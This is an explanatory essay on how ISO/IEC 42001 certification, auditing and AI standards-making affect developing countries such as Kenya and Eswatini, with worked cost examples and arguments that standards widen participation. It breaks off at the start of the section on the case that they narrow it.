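# Will International AI Standards Widen or Narrow Global Participation in AI Safety?

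## Standards, certificates and three kinds of participation

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for how organisations manage their work on artificial intelligence (AI), in December 2023. An organisation that meets its requirements can get a certificate from an outside auditor. ISO 9001, ISO's older standard for quality management, is also voluntary, yet many firms in developing (low- and middle-income) countries found they needed to meet it to sell abroad. The same may happen with ISO/IEC 42001. That might push developing countries to build their own ability to test, audit and govern AI, or it might mainly raise costs and shut people out.

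An imaginary company in Nairobi with a dozen employees sells software that sorts customer complaints written in Swahili and English. A Dutch retailer wants to buy the software, but its purchasing department first asks for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which the company doesn't have. The company now has to find out what the certificate covers, who can issue one that the retailer will accept and how much it will cost, and it may lose the contract in the meantime.

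The company would not be the first in Africa to get certified. Snode Technologies, a South African cyber-defence firm, announced its certificate in *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026) and says it is among the first organisations in the country to get one. In Kenya, officials already promote other ISO certificates as a way into foreign markets. *Firms told ISO standards key for global trade*, in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, describes a breakfast meeting for chief executives where speakers called ISO certification a practical requirement for international competitiveness. They discussed standards for quality, food safety, the environment, workplace safety, information security and business continuity. The article does not mention AI management, so the Dutch retailer's request would probably still surprise most of those attending.

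A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or guidance, and it is voluntary unless a law or a buyer demands it. In trade law, a technical regulation is a product requirement that a government makes mandatory. The Nairobi company faces a standard demanded by a buyer, not a regulation, but the difference may matter little to the company because it can't make the sale without the certificate.

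ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how well a given product performs. An auditor would look at how the company assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses risks and keeps records. The certificate would contain no accuracy figure for the complaint-sorting software in either Swahili or English.

### How ISO and IEC write a standard

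ISO was founded in 1947 and at first dealt mostly with mechanical engineering, according to Sankaran's *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025). Its members are national standards bodies, such as the Kenya Bureau of Standards, which represent their countries in ISO and adopt or write national standards. ISO has 173 members, according to the World Bank's *National Standards Bodies* (2025), but only the 130 full members can vote on draft standards. The other 43 are correspondent or subscriber members. IEC does similar work for electrical and electronic technology.

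National standards bodies have very different resources. In a World Bank and ISO survey of 116 of them, the median body in lower-middle-income countries, which include Kenya, had 96 full-time employees and a budget of about $2 million in 2024. The median body in high-income countries had 80 employees and a budget of about $13 million. The staff totals are a little misleading, because bodies in poorer countries more often have to run measurement and testing services as well. Only about 16 percent of the staff at the median lower-middle-income body develop standards, compared with 29 percent at the median high-income one. In lower-middle-income countries, 79 percent of the bodies also help draft technical regulations, compared with 35 percent in high-income countries.

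SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology, writes the international AI standards. ISO dates it to 2017, and the American national standards body, ANSI, runs its secretariat. Its working groups cover basic concepts, data, trustworthiness, uses of AI and computational methods, and it has joint groups with other committees on subjects such as testing and health. By September 2025 it had published 40 documents and had 61 more in progress, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Most of these are documents a firm could not be certified against, such as vocabularies, technical reports and guidance, for example on bias or on assessing an AI system's impact.

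A standard takes years to develop. The ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) record of ISO/IEC 42001 begins in October 2019, when SC 42 met in Tokyo and set up an advisory group on a management system standard for AI. The subcommittee approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and a project plan that October. The standard was published more than three years later.

According to ISO, a standard starts as a proposed project, which the committee's participating member countries vote on. A simple majority has to approve it, and at least five of them have to commit to the work and nominate experts. A working group of experts then writes drafts until its members agree. These experts act independently and do not speak for their countries. The participating members comment on the result, and the committee revises it. The draft then goes to every full member of ISO for a three-month vote, and a final text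 later goes out for a two-month vote. In both votes, the text passes if two-thirds of the participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes cast are against.

Each country has one vote in joint committees like SC 42, under the procedures that ISO/IEC (2026) adopted as the first single rulebook for both organisations. Kenya's vote would count as much as Germany's. SC 42 had 49 participating members and 26 observers in September 2025. If only those 49 members voted and none abstained, 13 countries could block a draft standard by voting against it.

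Shaping a standard is harder, because the working group settles most of the text before the main votes, and a country can contribute to that work only if it has experts to send. The ISO/IEC rulebook tells national bodies to make their technical position clear early, warns that raising substantial new comments at meetings is counterproductive, and encourages a national body to abstain if it lacks expert input. This is sensible advice for finishing a document, but it effectively tells countries with a vote and no specialists to stay quiet.

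National bodies are supposed to gather expertise through domestic committees, some of which mirror a particular ISO committee. Kenya's AI committee also covers software engineering, IT service management and IT governance, which ISO and IEC assign to two other subcommittees. The members who worked on the Kenya Bureau of Standards' draft national standard, *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Code of Practice for AI Applications* (2024), came from a few small technology firms, two universities, the airports authority, the national library service and a sugar company, among others. The code is for organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, and the sugar company may well use AI.

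### How a standard becomes a certificate

Once ISO and IEC have published a standard, each national standards body decides whether to adopt it as a national one. Kenya appears to have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, since the Kenya Bureau of Standards lists it in its draft code under a Kenya Standard number. Adoption alone does not oblige Kenyan companies to follow the standard. To satisfy the retailer, the Nairobi company needs certification, which is a written statement by an outside auditor that an organisation meets a standard.

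The retailer then has to decide whether to trust the auditor. Accreditation, the formal recognition that a certification body is competent to certify, exists to help with that decision. IAF's *FAQ* explains that in most countries a certification body can operate without accreditation (IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, was the worldwide association of accreditation bodies). Anybody can therefore offer AI audits. BSI, a British certification body, warned of a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers in *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, a company announcement carried in ITWeb. BSI had something to gain from the warning, because it was announcing its own accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 by the British and Dutch accreditation bodies, but the gap it described is real. SC 42 has tried to narrow that gap with ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which sets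 requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001.

A certificate is accepted abroad because accreditation bodies recognise one another's work. Under IAF's arrangement, a team of peers evaluated each accreditation body that wanted to join. Those that passed had to recognise certificates issued under all the other signatories' accreditation, within the arrangement's scope. IAF closed on 1 January 2026, and a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over.

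The Nairobi company may be able to do all this at home, since the Kenya Bureau of Standards sells certification as well as writing standards. The Dutch Accreditation Council accredits the bureau, and the bureau's managing director, Esther Ngari, told Business Quest that this accreditation gets its certificates recognised around the world. But she was commenting on an information security certificate, and accreditation is granted for particular standards, so accreditation for information security does not cover AI management. If the bureau has no accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, the company will need a certification body that does, quite possibly a foreign one such as BSI.

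Economists and trade officials call a country's institutions for standards, measurement, testing, certification and accreditation its quality infrastructure. Many of these institutions routinely carry out conformity assessment, which is any testing, inspection, audit or certification that checks whether someone has met the requirements. If a country lacks one of these services, its firms can usually buy it from abroad, at foreign prices.

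### Writing, selling and safety work

People who argue about whether AI standards will help developing countries "participate" can mean three different things. The first is writing the standards, which involves having experts in the working groups and a vote on the drafts. The second is selling in markets where buyers or governments demand the standards, which is what the Nairobi company cares about. The third is AI safety work, which means testing AI systems, auditing the organisations that run them, and supervision by public authorities. Part of this work is called AI assurance, which is assessing whether an AI system or the organisation behind it is trustworthy, and communicating the result.

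A standard can widen one kind of participation while narrowing another. Suppose the Nairobi company hires a consultant, passes an audit by a European certification body and wins the Dutch contract. Kenya now sells more AI abroad. But the company's only test engineer, who used to look for complaints that the software misread, has spent most of the year preparing records for the audit. The fees have gone to Europe, and no Kenyan auditor has learned anything. The standard has widened Kenya's part in the market, narrowed its part in safety work for at least that year, and left its part in writing standards unchanged. If the auditor were Kenyan, some of the fees would pay for local skill.

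The word "capacity" causes similar trouble, so from here on "safety capacity" means the people, institutions, tools and money a country has to find, test for, reduce and supervise AI risks. Counting certificates or adopted standards does not measure it. The Kenyan draft code recommends adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Kenya's safety capacity depends on whether people in the country can do that well and whether someone will pay them. CIPIT's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, proposes that governments without AI rules could use the standard as a starting point for writing them. Safety capacity would still also depend on whether the regulator has staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

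Eswatini is trying to build such capacity around standards. In October 2026 its national standards body and a partner organisation, AICE Africa, launched a centre for AI safety and standards, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The centre plans to draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO's guidance for AI risk management. It intends to train auditors and regulators, and proposes a laboratory to test AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure. AICE Africa's chief executive, John Kamara, wants the continent to rely less on outsiders to evaluate the AI it uses. Most of this is still a plan. The centre is starting with the standards body's internal operations, and it can offer certification only once it has validated methods, qualified people and suitable accreditation.

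There are three main views on how AI standards will affect participation. The first is that demand for certificates will widen it by giving developing countries a reason to build auditors, laboratories and regulators. The second is that this demand will narrow it by adding costs that small firms and poor countries cannot afford. The third is that countries should adapt the standards to what their own institutions can do before firms have to meet them. Proponents of these views disagree about how ISO 9001 spread and who gained from it, and about how much freedom trade law leaves a country to depart from an international standard. They also disagree about whether buyers and governments are starting to require AI standards, whose experts write them, and whether certified organisations behave differently from uncertified ones.

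## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires and how a firm is certified

If the Nairobi company seeks the certificate, it first has to buy and read the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). The requirements in clauses 4 to 10 take up only about twelve of its 51 pages, and most of the rest is annexes. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so the Dutch retailer could seek a certificate too.

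ISO and IEC give their management system standards the same clause numbers and titles, and some of the same wording. A company already certified to ISO 9001, or to the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, will therefore have some of the paperwork for ISO/IEC 42001.

### Clauses 4 to 10

Clause 4, on context, requires a company to identify the internal and external matters that affect its AI, such as laws, contracts and local culture, and who has a stake in it. The company must also identify its own role. If it builds and sells AI software, it is both a "producer" and a "provider" in the standard's vocabulary, which will make its audit longer. It must also set the boundaries of its management system in writing. These need not include the whole organisation, so a buyer should check that they include the product it wants.

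Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide the resources and make someone responsible for meeting the standard. In a company with a dozen employees, all of this may fall to the founder.

Clause 6, on planning, contains most of what is specific to AI. The company first sets its own criteria for which risks it will accept. It then carries out an AI risk assessment, in which it identifies risks to its AI objectives and analyses how they would affect the company, individuals and society. It estimates how likely the risks are where it can, compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. The method must give comparable results when the assessment is repeated.

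Next the company chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk or keep it in check. It checks them against the list in Annex A for any it has missed. It also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and its reasons for including or excluding controls. Management must then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

Clause 6 also requires an AI system impact assessment, which covers what the system could do to individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. Suppose the Nairobi software often sends urgent Swahili complaints to the wrong queue. The company might record this in its risk assessment mainly as a threat to the Dutch contract, but in the impact assessment it has to consider the customers who wait longer because they wrote in Swahili. It can use the impact assessment as part of the risk assessment. SC 42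 has since produced 39 pages of separate guidance on impact assessments, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025).

The remaining clauses are closer to those of any management system standard. *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?*, by the audit firm Sensiba, summarises them. Clause 7 covers resources, skills, communication and documents. Clause 8 requires the company to carry out its plans, including the risk and impact assessments. Clause 9 requires it to monitor and evaluate the results, including through an internal audit and a management review, and clause 10 requires it to correct failures and keep improving. The company can hire an outsider to do the internal audit, but not the body that will certify the company.

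### Controls, and what the standard leaves out

Annex A lists reference controls, for example on writing an AI policy and allocating roles, and Annex B gives 25 pages of guidance on putting them into practice. A company can leave out controls if it justifies doing so, and it can add its own. Annex C lists objectives a company might adopt and sources of risk it might consider. The objectives in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) include safety, privacy and robustness, and the risk sources include the level of automation.

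The standard sets no minimum accuracy or limit on bias, and it prescribes no particular test of a model. According to its introduction, it "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and leaves organisations to combine other frameworks and standards with their own experience. This is reasonable because no single error rate would suit both complaint-sorting software and a medical device. But it means two companies could sell identical software, accept very different error rates and both conform.

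Suppose the Nairobi company's own procedures say it will test the software on Swahili complaints every month and withdraw it if accuracy falls below 90 percent. An auditor who finds no test for March can record a failure. The standard sets no accuracy figure, so if the company had chosen 70 percent, the auditor would check its records against 70. The auditor could still object that the risk assessment ignored Swahili speakers, because auditors have to confirm that the client has identified the controls its risks require.

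### The audit and the three-year cycle

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general rulebook for auditing management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements it for AI. India's accreditation body, NABCB, sets the two standards side by side in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certification bodies that want accreditation.

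The company first applies to a certification body, describing the scope it wants, its sites, its staff, any outsourced work and any consultant who has helped it. The certification body then decides whether it is competent to do the audit, and can decline the application.

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the documents that describe the management system and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. If it isn't, they may postpone or cancel stage 2. In stage 2, they interview people, watch work and examine records to find out whether the company follows its documented system. They look only at a sample, and they must tell the company that this leaves some uncertainty.

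If the company has not met a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity. The certification body can accept a plan to fix a minor nonconformity, but it must verify the fix for a major one before granting a certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. The auditors may not suggest a cause or a solution. This protects their independence, but a first-time applicant may learn that its risk assessment is inadequate without learning how to write a better one. People who did not take part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

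A certificate lasts up to three years. The certification body must carry out a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, the first within twelve months of its certification decision. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, but they must cover complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. The company needs a recertification audit in the third year and must complete it before the certificate expires. If a company refuses these audits, the certification body suspends its certificate.

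The retailer can learn fairly little from the certificate itself. Under ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the supplement numbered ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. To learn which controls the company has adopted, the retailer would need to ask for the statement itself.

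The certificate also does not prove that the company obeys the law. A note in the general rulebook, which NABCB reproduces, warns that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, from the Estonian standards body, similarly describes the standard as a help in meeting legal obligations, not a replacement for them. Yet *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), a brochure from KPMG's Swiss certification body, promotes certification as a practical basis for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act.

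### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of auditors

Each auditor needs education or training at university level and four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and at least ten audit days or three full audits of management systems in the past five years. One year of AI-related work is a modest requirement for judging an AI risk assessment. ISO/IEC partly makes up for this by requiring the team as a whole to know about data quality, bias, impact assessment and machine learning.

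The rules for audit team leaders may be harder to meet in a country with no experienced AI auditors. A leader must have taken part in at least three audits supervised by someone who has already conducted three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, three information security audits can count instead. After that, such a country will have to bring in an experienced AI auditor or send its trainees abroad.

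Certification bodies also may not outsource these audits to other organisations, but they can hire individual outside auditors. A European body could hire a Kenyan auditor for the Nairobi audit, but it couldn't pass the work to a Kenyan audit firm. Certification bodies can audit remotely if they first analyse the risks. Remote auditing could save the company some travel costs and makes it easier to manage without a local auditor.

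To stay independent, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. A company that needs help has to pay somebody else for it. A company can withhold confidential material such as source code or raw data, and the certification body then decides whether it can audit the company adequately without it. If it can't, the audit doesn't go ahead until the company grants access.

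### How many days an audit takes

ISO/IEC 42006 sets audit time mainly by the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, from design to operation, and by the organisation's role. The Japanese Standards Association's edition, JSA's *情報技術－人工知能－ＡＩマネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項*, contains the full method. These are some of its starting figures for an initial audit, in eight-hour auditor days:

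| People in the AI life cycle | Producer | Provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 426–625 | 16.5 | 11 | 22 |

If all twelve people at the Nairobi company work on its AI, the starting figure is eight days. Part-time staff count in proportion to their hours. JSA excludes external service providers from the headcount, but Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* advises companies to include third-party vendors. A company near the top of a bracket should ask which rule its auditor uses.

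The certification body then adjusts the figure for the number of legal regimes, AI systems, high-risk uses, outside contracts and extra controls. The Japanese edition gives two example methods. One adds days, including a day for each legal regime after the first, so a Kenyan exporter working under both Kenyan and EU rules could need an extra day. The other changes the total by a percentage, from a 30 percent cut to a doubling. Two certification bodies could therefore quote different times for the same company.

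In the worked examples, the small firm needs far more audit time for its size than the large one. A medical AI developer with five people, three legal regimes and eight outside suppliers needs an initial audit of 10.3 days. A company with 10,500 employees, which uses one AI system to track working hours and has 427 people involved in the AI life cycle, needs 12 days. Some of the difference is reasonable, because the small firm's product is riskier and the firm has more roles. Still, its audit takes about two auditor days per employee, compared with roughly a thousandth of a day at the large company.

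Later visits are shorter. Surveillance should take about a third of the initial audit time each year, and recertification should take at least two-thirds of the time a new initial audit would take. These figures exclude travel.

### Who checks the auditors

Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. In India, a certification body fills in the NABCB checklist to show where its procedures meet each requirement, and NABCB's assessors mark whether they do. In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists ISO/IEC 42006 and a rule of ANAB's own among the accreditation requirements.

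The accreditation bodies evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011. Regional groups, including AFRAC in Africa and EA in Europe, support these peer evaluations.

Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran a recognition arrangement for laboratories alongside IAF's. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026) reports that IAF's successor also replaced ILAC and now runs a single arrangement. Existing accreditations remain valid, and the old marks can stay in use during the transition. According to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026), from the British accreditation body UKAS, the organisation brings together accreditation bodies and other interested parties from 142 countries and has a committee for development support.

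The merger changes little for the Nairobi company this year. It may matter more to a country that wants to build both an AI testing laboratory and a certification service, because its accreditation body can now seek recognition for both under one arrangement.

### What certification might cost a firm of 30

ISO/IEC 42006 sets the number of audit days but not what a day costs. KPMG lists factors that affect the total cost, such as a firm's size, its number of sites and AI uses, and how mature its existing systems are, but it gives no prices. Price ranges given by companies that sell audits or advice are weak evidence because those companies have a stake in how affordable certification looks. The cost figures below are therefore assumptions, and only the audit days come from the standard.

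This example compares two hypothetical firms that are identical except that one is Dutch and the other Kenyan. Each has 30 people, all involved in building and selling AI, so the initial audit takes 11.5 days before any adjustment. The example assumes that no adjustment applies and that both firms use a European certification body, which works remotely and charges $1,500 a day. It also assumes that each firm spends 100 days of staff time on preparation and 20 more days in each of the next two years, and hires a local consultant for 20 days.

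In this example, the Dutch firm earns $4.5 million a year and the Kenyan firm earns $750,000, a sixth as much. Local prices differ by the same factor. A day of staff time costs $420 in the Netherlands and $70 in Kenya, and a day of consultancy costs $1,200 and $200 respectively.

| Cost over three years | Dutch firm | Kenyan firm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Initial audit, 11.5 days | $17,250 | $17,250 |
| Two surveillance audits, about 7.7 days | $11,500 | $11,500 |
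| Staff time, 140 days | $58,800 | $9,800 |
| Consultancy, 20 days | $24,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $111,550 | $42,550 |
| Share of three years' revenue | 0.8% | 1.9% |

The Kenyan firm pays less in dollars than the Dutch firm, but more than twice the share of its revenue. The share is highest in the first year, at about 3.8 percent for the Kenyan firm and 1.9 percent for the Dutch firm. Renewing the certificate at the end of the third year would cost each firm at least another $11,500.

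The whole gap comes from the imported audit, because the example assumes that everything else costs the same share of revenue in both countries. The gap would disappear if a Kenyan auditor charged $250 a day and the Dutch buyer accepted that auditor's certificates. If the Kenyan firm had to import its consultant at the Dutch price, as well as its audit, its three-year cost would rise to about 2.8 percent of revenue.

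The result is also sensitive to staff time, the least certain assumption. A firm that already runs an information security system might need far fewer than 100 days to prepare, and one with no written procedures might need many more. Doubling the staff time in all three years would raise the cost to about 1.3 percent of revenue for the Dutch firm and 2.3 percent for the Kenyan one.

Expressing the cost as a share of revenue can also make certification look more affordable than it is for a firm that needs the certificate for only one customer. If the Kenyan firm's Dutch contract brought in $50,000 a year at a profit of 20 percent, the firm would make $30,000 in profit from it over three years, less than the $42,550 cost of getting and keeping the certificate. To cover the difference, the firm would need other customers who wanted the certificate, or savings from running its AI better.

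## The case that AI standards will widen participation

The Kenyan firm in the cost example would lose money if its certificate won it only one Dutch contract. People who expect AI standards to widen participation would reply that the firm can show the same certificate to every other buyer. They would add that without a shared standard, the firm already has the expense of answering each buyer's questions separately, following each country's rules and working out its own methods for managing AI.

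ISO's *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance*, a policy brief for governments and national standards bodies, contains most of the arguments that AI standards will widen participation. Korea's standards agency paid for it under ISO's programme for developing countries. Staff of the World Trade Organization (WTO) reviewed it, although a disclaimer attributes its views to the authors alone. *AI governance and standards*, a July 2025 policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), makes a similar case on behalf of business. ISO publishes the standards and many of ICC's members sell across borders, so both organisations have something to gain if more countries use them.

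### Showing a distant buyer what it cannot see

The Dutch retailer can try the complaint-sorting software before buying it, but it can't easily tell whether the Nairobi company will keep testing the software and fix it when it fails. An unknown supplier can't rely on its reputation as a well-known one can, so it needs another way to show that it is well run. Economists call this signalling and have tested the idea on ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001. ISO says firms can use certification to "signal quality and trustworthiness" to customers, investors and regulators, and so gain an advantage at home and abroad.

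Suppose a buyer is choosing among ten unknown suppliers that look the same from abroad. Six manage their AI well and four manage it badly. A contract with a good supplier earns the buyer $30,000, and a contract with a bad one costs it $60,000. If the buyer picks at random, its average result depends on who has a certificate:

| Suppliers the buyer picks from | Average result per contract |
|---|---:|
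| All ten, with no certificates | −$6,000 |
| Certified: six good, none bad | $30,000 |
| Certified: six good, two bad | $7,500 |
| Certified: six good, four bad | −$6,000 |
| Certified: two good, two bad | −$15,000 |

Without certificates, the buyer is better off avoiding all ten suppliers, so the six good firms lose the sale along with the bad ones. With certificates, the buyer can expect a profit from a certified supplier even if half the bad ones pass the audit. If all the bad ones pass, the buyer learns nothing from the certificate. In the last row, four of the good firms can't afford an audit, and the buyer does worse choosing from the certified suppliers than from all ten. So signalling works only if certification is easier for well-run firms than for badly run ones and most well-run firms can afford it.

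Buyers also have to accept the certificate in place of at least some of their own checks. In a company press release, *Among the Giants* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group promises that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will let customers skip vendor reviews that would otherwise take months. Its chairman, Mohan Vasudevan, says a "profound trust deficit" holds back AI in Asia-Pacific companies more than any lack of innovation. Aventra is advertising, but it probably knows what its customers ask for. It already had an information security certificate and an outside auditor's report on its data controls, and it still saw a trust problem. Buyers may therefore want the AI certificate as well as the older credentials, in which case it would help a new exporter less.

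The signal would be more useful to the retailer if it covered the software as well as the company's procedures. ISO/IEC 42007 could help, since ISO describes it as a framework for designing certification and other assessment schemes for AI systems.

### One standard instead of many national rules

A company that exports to five countries may have to meet five sets of AI requirements. ICC argues in a paper that national and regional requirements raise costs for firms of every size and slow both AI adoption and cross-border work. *Harmonised AI standards to reduce fragmented global rules* (2025), ICC's summary of the paper, adds that small firms are hit hardest because they lack the resources to deal with each country's rules separately. An international standard would give them one set of practices to learn, which ICC expects would make it easier for them to enter new markets.

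The WTO shares this concern. According to a summary carried by WITA, a Washington trade association, its World Trade Report 2025 concludes that AI can drive inclusive growth only if countries invest in the right policies and cooperate to stop digital regulation from fragmenting. A chapter of that report, *International cooperation to make trade and AI work for all* (2025), argues for closer trade cooperation so that more people benefit from AI. This supports common rules in general, but a country could accept it without thinking that ISO/IEC 42001 is the right common rule.

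How much a firm saves depends on how many markets it sells in. Suppose the Kenyan firm of 30 people would have to spend $15,000 over three years to meet each foreign country's own AI requirements. Under a shared standard, it would spend $42,550 on certification, as in the earlier example, plus $3,000 per country on requirements the standard doesn't cover. The shared standard would save the firm $17,450 if it exports to five countries, but cost it an extra $18,550 if it exports to two. The firm would need at least four export markets to save money, and a small firm selling abroad for the first time may have only one.

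Common terms can save money even in a single market. ICC points out that standards bodies define risk, transparency and robustness differently. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a shared AI vocabulary, so a Dutch contract and a Kenyan test report could at least use the same words in the same sense.

All this assumes that governments accept the shared standard in place of their own requirements. If they require both, the firm pays for both. ICC sees this danger in Europe, where the European Commission asked two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Once the EU cites such a harmonised standard, firms that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching law. ICC acknowledges that ISO and IEC standards carry no such presumption unless the European bodies adopt them. It wants regional standards to be identical to international ones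 wherever possible, and governments to use international standards in their purchasing.

### Methods a firm doesn't have to invent

ISO calls its standards a "cost-effective means of disseminating knowledge across borders". Once experts from many countries have written a method down, a company anywhere can use it without repeating their work. National standards bodies can adopt the text as it is or adjust it to local needs.

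The Nairobi company's software is a classifier, which sorts each complaint into one of several categories. ISO/IEC TS 4213 sets out ways to measure how well classifiers perform, ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes ways to measure bias, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes ways to reduce it. The company's test engineer could use these documents to check whether the software makes more mistakes in Swahili than in English, and to reduce the gap if it does. Without them, the engineer would have to search the research literature or make up a test.

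International standards could save governments work. ISO argues that they give every country a foundation for its technical guidelines, risk management and regulation. A regulator with few staff could start from an existing impact assessment method and spend its time on issues specific to its country.

The argument is more convincing for these testing and assessment documents than for ISO/IEC 42001. A company can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without reading ISO/IEC TS 4213, so foreign demand for certificates would spread testing methods only if risk assessments or auditors' questions led companies to the testing and assessment documents. Companies can also learn some of this material without buying a standard. ICC notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a free AI risk management framework, along with a table that maps it to ISO/IEC 42001.

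A company also needs someone who can understand the standards. ICC concedes that many organisations struggle to adopt AI standards because they lack awareness, technical expertise or clarity about regulation. It calls for practical guides, which it thinks open communities can write better than standards committees. It also calls for governments and industry leaders to invest in training.

The methods must also still suit the technology when a standard comes out. ISO accepts that consensus takes time and that AI moves quickly, and it thinks standards help most by establishing basic structures for governance and risk management. This is plausible, because a routine for recording and reviewing failures will probably stay useful longer than a test designed for one year's models.

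### Work for local auditors, trainers and regulators

The local-demand argument links exports most directly to safety capacity. When foreign buyers ask for certificates, local firms start paying for audits and training. This gives people in the country a reason to learn to provide these services, and universities and training companies a reason to teach the skills. Regulators and hospitals can then hire the people who have learned them. ISO also describes conformity assessment as useful to governments as well as firms, since both need assurance that AI systems meet requirements.

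The market has to be large enough to support an auditor. The 30-person firm in the cost example needs about 19 audit days over three years, or a little over six a year. If an auditor can spend 150 days a year on audits, about 23 such firms would keep one auditor fully employed. Kenya might reach that number fairly soon if buyers started asking for certification, but a much smaller country might not. Auditors who also audit information security could start with fewer AI clients. They could also work remotely for clients abroad and might undercut European auditors, if buyers trusted the certificates.

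Institutions in Eswatini have started building an AI safety and standards centre in Mbabane before there is much sign of foreign demand for certificates. allAfrica reports that the national standards body will provide leadership and standards expertise, while AICE Africa will transfer technical skills. The partners expect universities to help with research and training, and plan a regional summit in July 2027. Ncamiso Mhlanga, who heads the standards body, explained the centre by pointing to the growing use of AI in businesses and public services, which standards bodies need to be able to assess. This domestic demand suggests that a country can have good reasons to train auditors even if no foreign buyer asks for a certificate, and that exports may deserve only part of the credit if the centre succeeds.

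Firms must also buy the services locally. When Snode Technologies sought its certificate in South Africa, SanCert did the assessment. How much such an audit adds to a country's skills depends on where the auditors live and whether they bring trainees.

Even a thriving local audit business would build safety capacity only if its skills carried over to other safety work. An auditor who has read fifty AI risk assessments has probably learned to spot a careless one, which would be valuable to a regulator, but may never have attacked a model to see how it fails. The local-demand argument would succeed in full only if some of the money from certification reached people who test AI systems, perhaps because auditors began to ask their clients for better test results.

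### What the standards bodies promised in Seoul

ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, made joint promises on inclusion at the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2–3 December 2025. Before the summit, ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, said the aim should be that "no one is left behind", according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. One of the summit's four themes was inclusion and capacity building, with a focus on emerging economies. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) predicted more than 300 participants from 65 countries, but ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) put attendance at about 270, from 49 countries.

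In the Seoul Statement, the three bodies committed to considering the social setting of AI when they write standards, and to studying how standards and human rights affect each other. They also promised to strengthen an "inclusive, dynamic multistakeholder community" that develops and applies AI standards, and to work with governments and companies on capacity building.

These last two promises matter most to developing countries. The promise on capacity building comes closest to the local-demand argument, because the bodies say training programmes built on international standards can help close AI divides. But the Statement contains no budget, deadline or number of people to train, so it will be hard to tell whether the bodies have kept their promises. It also describes the process for writing standards as already inclusive, which leaves some doubt about what the bodies intend to change.

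When the World Bank published a report on standards and development in 2025, ISO said in *International Standards at the heart of development* (2025) that every country has "full and equal opportunity" to take part through its national standards body. Its secretary-general, Sergio Mujica, added that standards will reach their full potential for development only if all countries can help create them and put them into practice. But in its action plan for developing countries for 2026–2030, ISO recognises that many of its members there need support to take part effectively, and it offers them training and technical assistance.

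ITU has continued this work in 2026. Onoe (2026) argued in *AI for Good 2026*, written after ITU's annual AI summit, that standards help companies of all sizes reach global markets. Seizo Onoe, who directs ITU's standardisation work, also announced a new AI for Good Lab to help developing countries bring together AI products, skills, standards and policy. Onoe acknowledged problems that standards can't solve, noting that only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI and about 2.2 billion people still don't use the internet. In a briefing for member states, ITU also listed training based on standards as a 2026 addition to the AI standards database it runs with ISO and IEC. If that training reaches auditors and test engineers as well as committee members, it could supply some of the skills that the local-demand argument assumes already exist.

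## The case that AI standards will narrow participation

ITU's training could help a country that already has a few auditors and test engineers. People who expect AI standards to narrow participation worry about countries with almost none, where buyers may ask firms for certificates long before anyone local can issue them.

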